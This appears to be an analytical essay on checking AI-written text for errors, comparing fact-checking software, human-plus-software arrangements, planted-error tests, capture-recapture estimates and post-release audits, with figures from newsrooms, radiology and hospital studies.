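GauntletScore, sold by Hobbs and Hinson's company, puts each part of a claim to AI models from different providers and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported its results on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of supported claims it accepts, was 79.51%. The best rival on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, had 79.45%, and five systems were within about a point of each other, so no published system was clearly better on this benchmark.

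Hobbs and Hinson stand to gain from a good result, but they have released the predictions, so anyone can recalculate the score. The more important limitation is that the benchmark supplies the right document for every claim, while in practice a checker has to find it first.

GauntletScore also did worse on the part of the benchmark that pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, which is the part closest to checking a model-written summary. Most of these summaries are correct, and many of the faulty ones have a single wrong detail, such as two sides swapped. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries (58%), while one of its models working alone caught 21 (37%). A planner's estimate could therefore be far too high if it assumes a 77% catch rate on such text.

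False alarms matter even at the average rates. If five of 100 claims are wrong, GauntletScore would catch about four of them and wrongly flag 17 correct ones. Simple rules can be worse. One that GauntletScore uses, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-5 checker that works without a supplied answer or source. One GPT-5 model looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers, and a second removes false alarms. People reviewed 316 of the remaining flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure the catch rate, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 67% for mathematical errors to 54% for wrong cross-references.

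This is about twice the share that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, but many of the errors planted for GPT-5 were miscalculations or wrong formulas rather than flaws in a trial's design. GPT-5 is well over a year old, so a current model would probably find more.

Some software now replaces the second person in data extraction. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared two AI tools with pairs of human extractors on 30 articles. Elicit, a research tool, found 92% of the data, and 92% of what it extracted was right. For ChatGPT, the figures were 89% and 91%. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2% of the data the model extracted was wrong. But *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* raises concerns about bias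 because several studies in this field had models assess their own output.

### A model and a program that fail differently

Two automated checkers can work well together if they make errors for different reasons. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a language model and a rule-based program on the numbers in papers written by AI agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment.

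The program handles each number in three steps:

1. It looks for the value in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding.
2. It counts how many words the sentence or table cell shares with the label on the matching result. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which is a good match.
3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. If any of these decoys matches a label as well as the real number does, the program doesn't certify the claim.

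Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the claim.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. Of 53 numbers that people had judged unsupported, Claude accepted 19 and the program accepted 7. But the program also failed to certify about half of the numbers that people could trace. Someone therefore still has to check each uncertified number, although most of them will be right.

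Claude and the program did better together than either did alone. On 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of the methods, both checkers accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. Of the 35 unsupported numbers among the 129, Claude accepted 11 and the program 6. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to accept about two of the same ones, and they accepted one. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the two tend to miss the same errors.

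An organisation that let those 52 numbers pass would have sent the other 77 to a person, made up of 34 of the 35 unsupported numbers and 43 sound ones. This would have cut human checking by about 40%, but the reduction would be smaller on a typical paper because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many numbers that the program could certify. GauntletScore shows a similar pattern. Its first two models both confidently judged 20% of claims to be supported, and 98.7% of those judgements were correct.

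The two checkers aren't completely independent, because Claude saw only the matches the program retrieved. If the right result wasn't among them, Claude had little chance of tracing the number.

### Der Spiegel's own tool

In *Der Spiegel*'s prototype, AI agents compare each statement with the model's existing knowledge and with web pages. Models score each statement, and the software highlights possible errors and provides sources. People investigate the statements with low scores.

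The tool was still in beta when the Online News Association described it, apparently in late 2024, and the magazine was considering a wider rollout. The association gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate. It said the prototype has "shown promise" and that models sometimes produce incorrect results, which isn't enough to decide how far to rely on the tool.

Software that searches the web for support could easily approve the false claim about coffee for the same reason a hurried person would, so both checkers could miss it. The magazine's plan to add its own press archive might make this worse, since the 29 articles were in that archive. A useful evaluation would include familiar falsehoods like this one as well as wrong names and dates.

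### Why a good AI didn't help radiologists

An expert given a second opinion may not use it well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The 2019 system estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists.

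The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when it was uncertain. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' assessments by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the two sources of evidence as independent, even though both came from the same X-ray.

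An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's evidence alone would also turn even odds into 3 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the radiologist should combine them to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI's evidence comes from the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 75%.

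A fact-checker who confirms a figure in a newspaper may feel much surer of it after seeing that a model has confirmed it too. If the model relied on the same newspaper, its confirmation adds no evidence. Software should therefore show its sources, so that the checker can see whether the evidence is new.

Both the radiologists and the people shown AI explanations in the experiments were bad at judging when to change their minds because of the AI. The radiologists, experts looking at a probability, used the AI too little, whereas the people shown explanations, mostly laypeople reading persuasive text, accepted too many wrong answers.

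For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They also calculate that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The result comes from X-rays and an old model, so it doesn't settle how to check text. But it suggests trying a system where software passes the claims it can confirm reliably and a person checks the rest without seeing the software's scores.

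### Software first, software second or both at once

A verification layer can combine a person and software in three main ways.

In a software-first arrangement, the software checks every claim and a person checks only those it flags. This is the cheapest arrangement, but no one sees the errors the software misses. If the person also reads the other claims, they may check them less carefully because the software has marked them as correct.

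When a person checks first, they compare every claim with its source, and the software then looks for errors among the claims they passed. The person must then recheck any claims it flags. The software's results don't influence the person's first judgment, but they may defend that judgment when the software disagrees, and they may take less care if they know another check follows.

**When both check at once**, the person and the software review the same draft without seeing each other's marks, and someone settles every disagreement. This takes slightly longer because the disagreements include claims that only the person flagged, but settling those can remove some of the person's false alarms.

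The table shows how these might compare for a report with 100 claims, ten of them wrong. The person catches 70% of the errors, raises false alarms on 5% of correct claims and needs 4.8 minutes per claim. The software catches 77% of the errors and raises false alarms on 18% of correct claims, which are GauntletScore's average rates. The last column uses the earlier assumption that neither checker can detect 15% of the errors. The figures also depend on the assumption that when a flag leads to a second look at a claim the person has already checked, the second look gets the right answer.

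| Arrangement | Person's time | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left if 15% are invisible to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no software | 8 hours | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Software first, person checks only its flags | 1.9 hours | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Person first, then software | 9.4 hours | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Person and software at once | 9.8 hours | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Two people at once | 17 hours | 0.9 | 1.8 |

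Running the software first saves three quarters of the time but leaves more errors than one person working alone. It suits text that nobody would otherwise check, such as the online articles that *Der Spiegel* doesn't have time to check. The person could also use some of the hours saved to check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, regardless of the software's results.

Adding software after the person removes nearly as many errors as the formula allows and adds less than an hour and a half of work. Under these assumptions, it does about as well as a second person, who would need another full day. The result depends heavily on the software. At GauntletScore's 58% on news summaries, 1.3 errors would remain even if the software's misses were unrelated to the person's.

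No study has compared these arrangements on model-written text. The weakest assumption is probably that the first checker's second look is reliable, since someone who has just passed a claim isn't the best person to reconsider it. Another colleague could settle the disagreements in a sample of reports, which would show how often the first checker was wrong to stand by a claim.

Running the software in parallel with the human checker lets the organisation record what each one flags independently, and so learn which errors each catches that the other misses. If the software runs last, it checks a draft that the person has already corrected, so the organisation can't tell whether it would have caught the same errors.

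### Making the second check different

The likely shared misses depend on who is being paired:

| Pair | Errors both are likely to miss | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with the same documents | Falsehoods in those documents | Ask one of them to find original data or contact somebody involved |
| A person and software that searches the web | Claims that many websites repeat | Require the source behind each website's figure |
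| A person and software that sees one passage | Omissions and qualifications elsewhere in the document | Give both the whole document |
| A drafting model and the same model as checker | False facts that the model has learned | Use a different model and require evidence from outside it |

Having a model check its own work is easy to set up, and it can catch errors. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, and GPT-5 recognised from memory that the true figure was about 0.3 million. But if GPT-5 had learned the wrong figure and written the paper itself, it would probably have approved the mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite work by Song (2026) in which a different model found errors that a reviewer using the same model as the writer missed. The reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence, so a weak model from another company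 is not necessarily a better choice.

### Finish the first check before paying for a second

When some claims are still unchecked, checking them is a better use of time than adding a second checker. Suppose the person in the example has checked only 80 of the 100 claims, and those 80 contain eight of the ten errors. Checking the other 20 would take 1.6 hours and remove 1.4 errors on average. Having a second person recheck the first 80 would take 6.4 hours and remove 1.7, even if the two people's misses were unrelated. The first option removes more than three times as many errors per hour.

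Once every claim has had one proper check, the cheapest next step is usually software that is given the original draft and the sources. A second person is worth the time for claims where an error would do serious harm, or for judgments software makes poorly, such as whether a summary fairly represents a long document. At 20 minutes each, checking five such claims in a report would take an hour and 40 minutes. The second person should work from the draft and the sources, without seeing the first checker's marks.

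## How to measure whether the checking works

The comparison of checking arrangements used catch rates that were either measured on other people's tasks or assumed. An organisation can replace these with its own figures. It can plant errors in drafts and measure the share its checkers catch. It can also have two people check the same draft separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many errors the draft contained. Auditing claims after release shows which errors reached readers.

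### Planting errors in daily work

Airports have long tested their security officers with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags and records whether the officers report them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software inserted an image into the scans of 2.9% of bags. When an officer reported one, the screen immediately showed that it was a test, and the officer had to examine the scan again without the inserted image.

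A similar procedure for text could work like this:

1. Someone who won't be checking the draft chooses error types from the log of mistakes in earlier drafts. If half of the model's mistakes were real figures attached to the wrong year, half of the planted errors should be too. Some should be omissions, such as a deleted "in patients under 65".
2. The same person confirms that a claim is right, saves the original draft, and changes the claim in a copy. A colleague confirms from the source that the new version is wrong.
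3. Checkers receive the altered copy in their normal queue with the normal deadline. They know that the organisation plants errors, but not when or where, and they can't open the list.
4. When the checkers finish, an editor transfers their valid corrections to the original draft, which never contained the planted errors.
5. Software searches the final text for the wording of every planted error and blocks release if it finds one.

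Using the original draft is safer than undoing the planted errors one by one, because an editor could overlook one or repair it badly.

The second step takes some care, because planted errors can look out of place without careful editing. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers and judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences. In the CSIRO experiment, Irons and colleagues edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail, so that participants couldn't spot them by their style. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a junior radiologist put up to seven errors into each of 100 reports and left another 20 clean. Specialists then decided together which errors to keep, and 397 remained.

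Suppose an organisation plants two errors in each of 20 reports and its checkers find 30 of the 40. The catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If they found 75 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 66% to 82%. Forty planted errors are enough to rule out a catch rate of 50%, but too few to show whether a new tool has raised it from 70% to 80%. If the checkers never reached some of the 40 claims, according to the log, those claims belong in the coverage figure, not the catch rate.

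The draft will also contain the model's own errors, so someone needs to investigate every flag that isn't on the list before counting it as a false alarm.

Testing individual checkers takes many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that each officer needed about 100 tests before the scores could give a first indication of who was better. At that point, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard, which took 214 tests on average. At two planted errors per report, a checker would reach that number after 107 reports.

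### When planted errors are too easy

When this method fails, it usually overstates how many errors the checking catches. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors of different severity, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. A tester can therefore raise or lower the catch rate by choosing different errors.

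In the airport study's covert tests, auditors regularly tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found 79% of them, a lower rate than for the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who scores 90% on planted images to find 90% of real threats. But officers who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are still useful for comparing people or periods.

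Officers also found a larger share of the planted images over the years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have recognised images they had seen before. A text checker could similarly learn that the tester always moves dates by one year. Each planted error should therefore be used only once, and the tester should change from time to time.

Planting errors also affects the checkers' behaviour. Airports plant test items partly to keep officers alert when real threats are very rare, so the catch rate may fall if the tests stop. But planting can also make checkers less careful. An officer who learns that a bag contains no planted item may assume that it is safe, and a text checker who has found the usual two planted errors may stop looking. Varying the number of errors from draft to draft, and sometimes planting none, makes text checkers less likely to stop early.

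### Comparing two independent checkers

Two people can check the same draft separately and use their results to estimate how many errors it contains, without anyone planting errors in it. The mathematician George Polya's one-page note *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) sets out the calculation. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, demographers and physicists were using it before Polya's note appeared.

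Let *M* be the unknown number of errors in the draft. One checker finds each error with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and neither result affects the other. If the first finds *A* errors, the second finds *B*, and *C* are on both lists, then on average:

*A* ≈ *Mp*, *B* ≈ *Mq*, *C* ≈ *Mpq*

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both unknown probabilities:

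*M* = (*Mp* × *Mq*) ÷ *Mpq* ≈ *AB* ÷ *C*

Together the checkers have found *A* + *B* − *C* different errors. Subtracting these from the total gives the number that both missed:

errors remaining ≈ *AB* ÷ *C* − (*A* + *B* − *C*) = (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*) ÷ *C*

If one checker finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they have found 36 different errors, so about four remain. The second checker's list works like a set of planted errors for the first, who found 18 of the 24, or 75%. If the first checker's 30 errors are also 75% of the total, the total is 40.

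The derivation takes a shortcut by treating the average numbers as the actual ones. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supports it with a rigorous theorem. The result is still imprecise when the numbers are small. Even if the two checkers are completely independent, the 95% interval for lists of this size runs from 0 to about 15 remaining errors. If no error is on both lists, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Cut the Knot describes a variant that divides by *C* + 1 instead, but with so little overlap it would be better to combine the lists from several drafts.

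Someone has to remove the false alarms before doing the calculation. If each list also contained five false alarms that weren't on the other, the lists would have 35 and 29 items, with 18 on both, and the estimated total would rise from 40 to 56.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

Suppose the same draft also contains ten errors that neither checker could detect, such as false claims that appear in every source they use. The lists would still contain 30, 24 and 18 errors, so the formula would still give four remaining errors, when there would actually be 14.

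The estimate can be too low even if every error is visible. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each checker catches 90% of the 20 easy ones and 30% of the 20 difficult ones. Each finds 24 errors on average (18 easy and 6 difficult), and 18 are on both lists, so together they find 30. The formula gives a total of 32, implying that two remain, but ten do. The lists overlap heavily because both checkers find most of the easy errors, which makes the checkers look more thorough than they are.

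A similar mistake can be larger with more rounds of checking. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* compares the expected number of errors left with the estimate you get by assuming that all errors are equally easy to find. In every example with four rounds, the estimate was too low by a factor of at least 2.5, and in one plausible case by a factor of 22.

Omissions are likely to be among the errors that every checker misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven of the remaining cases, Litvak had deleted information. People may have the same difficulty, because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing.

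An organisation can test whether two checkers miss the same errors by giving them the same draft with planted errors. If one misses 25% of the planted errors and the other misses 40%, about 10% should get past both if their misses are unrelated. If 20% get past both, the formula will underestimate the errors left in their ordinary work. The formula can also overestimate, for example if one checker is much better with names and the other with numbers, because their lists will then overlap too little. But checkers often use the same sources and struggle with the same errors, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

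### Auditing released claims

An audit measures the result that matters to readers. The organisation randomly samples all the claims it has released, including those that nobody checked, and a different person investigates each sampled claim thoroughly. Lijo (2026) calls such an audit "the key instrument" in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves. In Lijo's method, the auditor does not know whether the author used AI. Auditors of a checking stage should also not see the first checker's name, marks or notes until they have reached their own verdict.

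Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean audit, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the remaining error rate is 0.99%. A common shortcut for this limit is to divide three by the number of claims, which gives 1%. If the auditor finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

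At 20 minutes per claim, such an audit would take 100 hours and cost $3,000 at $30 an hour. Auditing 25 claims a week would spread the work over 12 weeks, but the result would then describe the whole period and could hide a recent decline. The claims should also come from many different documents. If one wrong table has made 15 claims in a report wrong, a sample from only three reports may include all of them or none.

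The limit of 1% is valid only if the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who catches half the errors could pass all 300 claims when the true rate is about 2%. If the auditor uses the same sources as the first checker, a clean result may show only that the two agree. *Der Spiegel*'s archive confirmed the claim about coffee 29 times, so an auditor would have needed the trade data to check it. Auditors therefore need more time than the first checker, and permission to buy data, request the original document or phone someone who knows.

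They also need to look for omissions. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. This is impractical for 300 claims, but each month an auditor could take a few released summaries, read their sources, and write down what a fair summary should include before looking at the released version.

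Claims that could do serious harm need a separate sample, even when the overall error rate is low. An organisation that releases 10,000 claims a month at an error rate of 1% releases about 100 wrong ones. If only one of those gives a wrong dose, a random sample of 300 claims could easily miss it.

### From 10 errors to about 5

An organisation can use measured figures to calculate what its checking stage achieves. The basic formula must also include the share of flagged errors that somebody corrects. For example, a report might have 200 claims, of which 5% are wrong. Checkers examine 80% of the claims and catch 70% of the errors in them. *Der Spiegel*'s editors rejected one in eight proposed changes, so the example assumes that seven in eight flagged errors lead to a correction.

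| Stage | Calculation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 200 × 5% | 10 |
| In claims that somebody checked | 10 × 80% | 8 |
| Flagged | 8 × 70% | 5.6 |
| Corrected | 5.6 × 7/8 | 4.9 |
| Left in the text | 10 − 4.9 | 5.1 |

Of the 5.1 remaining errors, 2.0 are in claims nobody checked, 2.4 in claims a checker passed, and 0.7 in claims where someone rejected a valid flag. Changing one factor at a time shows how much each contributes.

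| Change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Correct every flagged error | 4.4 |
| Raise coverage from 80% to 100% | 3.9 |
| Raise the catch rate from 70% to 90% | 3.7 |
| Halve the incoming error rate to 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Full coverage, a 90% catch rate and every flagged error corrected | 1.0 |

The largest single gain in the table comes from a better draft. A different model, or one that works from supplied documents, might halve the incoming errors without any extra checking time. Checkers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, but even if the catch rate fell from 70% to 60%, only 2.9 errors would remain, fewer than with any single change to the checking.

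The best use of an hour depends on how long each change takes. At 4.8 minutes per claim, checking the remaining 40 claims takes 3.2 hours and removes 1.2 errors, or about 0.4 per hour. Having a colleague review the rejected flags could remove more errors per hour, but that also depends on the false alarms.

### What false alarms and bad corrections add

In this example, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the person responsible for the report receives 7.6 false alarms along with the 5.6 real errors. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take 76 minutes.

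Suppose that person rejects three quarters of the false alarms, or 5.7, along with the 0.7 valid flags. A colleague who spends ten minutes on each of these 6.4 rejected flags needs 64 minutes. If the colleague is always right, this removes 0.7 errors, nearly twice as many per hour as checking the remaining claims.

The other 1.9 false alarms lead to changes in correct claims. If half of those changes make the claim wrong, they add 0.95 errors. If one in ten of the 4.9 genuine corrections also introduces a new error, that adds another 0.49. These shares are invented, but with them the report ends up with about 6.5 errors instead of 5.1, and checking has removed a net 3.5 of the original ten. *Der Spiegel* does a final recheck to prevent these added errors. Rechecking about seven changed claims at 4.8 minutes each would take just over half an hour.

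An audit can then test the whole calculation. At 6.5 errors per 200 claims, a thorough audit of 300 released claims should find about ten. If it finds 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the checkers probably catch a smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones. If it finds only two or three, the drafts may have improved, or the auditor may be missing errors. Planting a few errors in the auditor's copy, but never in the released version, would help show which.

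### Records to keep

These measurements require a record of what happened to each claim:

| Record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Sales rose 12% in 2025", report 41, paragraph 6 | Coverage, and comparing two checkers' lists |
| Source | Annual report, page 12, table 3, 2025 column | Letting an auditor repeat the check |
| Verdict | Right, wrong or not ascertainable | Catch rate and false alarms |
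| Time | 6 minutes | Budgets, and signs of haste |
| Outcome | Corrected, rejected with a reason, or cut | Share of flagged errors that somebody corrects |

The record for a wrong claim should also include the type of error and how much harm it could have done. Hospitals that test AI-written documents already collect this. Under the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, doctors fill in one form per document and sort the errors into seven categories, including omissions, contradictions and content that the sources don't support. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. After a few months, this log shows which errors to plant.

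*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, covers AI decisions about people, but much of it also suits AI-generated text. The regulator asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also asks them to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance for their tests. Setting these before the test is sensible, because a manager who has already seen a catch rate of 62% may decide that 60% is good enough.

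### Signs of decline

Records can also reveal a problem between tests. It is easy to monitor whether checkers are approving almost everything, spending less time on each claim, or raising very few flags. The ICO has warned since 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation.

None of these signs proves that anything is wrong, because their meaning depends on how many errors the drafts contain. In the example above, checkers should flag 5.6 real errors per report on average, so even with no false alarms, only about 0.4% of reports would have no flags. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the same checkers would find no real errors in about a third of reports.

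Falling time per claim is also ambiguous, because checkers may speed up whether or not their trust in the AI is justified. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate rightly spends less time checking as the AI improves. A worker who wrongly believes the AI has improved also spends less time, but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of short business reports. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently.

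A planted-error test can show whether faster checkers are missing more errors. If time per claim has fallen by a third and the catch rate hasn't changed, the checkers have become more efficient. If the catch rate has fallen too, the organisation should look at caseloads and deadlines before blaming individuals. Some records are clear without a test, such as one showing that a checker approved a claim in ten seconds when the source takes 30 seconds to open.

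### What organisations have published

No organisation appears to have published a catch rate for staff who check AI-written text as part of their normal work. The available evidence comes mostly from audits, announcements and small studies in hospitals.

The American technology site CNET carried out the most informative newsroom audit after someone pointed out a factual error in an AI-written article. It re-examined all 77 articles from a trial of its own AI system and corrected 41, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. A human editor had reviewed and modified every article, according to the editor-in-chief's statement in MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. Most of the corrections were apparently minor, such as incomplete company names, and the AI system is now several years old. The audit counted the flawed articles that got past the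 editors but not the errors they had already removed, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

Bloomberg had to correct at least three dozen AI-written article summaries in the first three months of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted by Price (2025) in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries*. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards (The Washington Times, 2025). Neither account explains how Bloomberg arrived at this figure. It would be a useful measurement if it came from a random audit. If it counts every uncorrected summary as acceptable, it misses the errors that nobody corrected, as any count of published corrections does.

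Medicine has come closer to measuring how well checkers catch errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, review fixed about 88% of the faulty ones. But the software was transcribing speech, and a doctor who remembers the conversation has an advantage over someone checking a report on an unfamiliar subject.

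In another hospital study, researchers audited 50 AI drafts of emergency department discharge notes and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*). Six doctors edited the draft containing the invention. Five removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a removal rate of 83%, but with so few doctors the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so the researchers doubted that the omissions were critical to safety.

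Researchers have also used planted errors to measure how many errors professionals catch, although not in AI-written text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports containing omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Radiology reports are short, and some of these errors are visible without opening a source, so a checker would probably catch a smaller share in a long report full of citations. But the test shows that professionals will take part in this kind of measurement and that it can produce a clear result.
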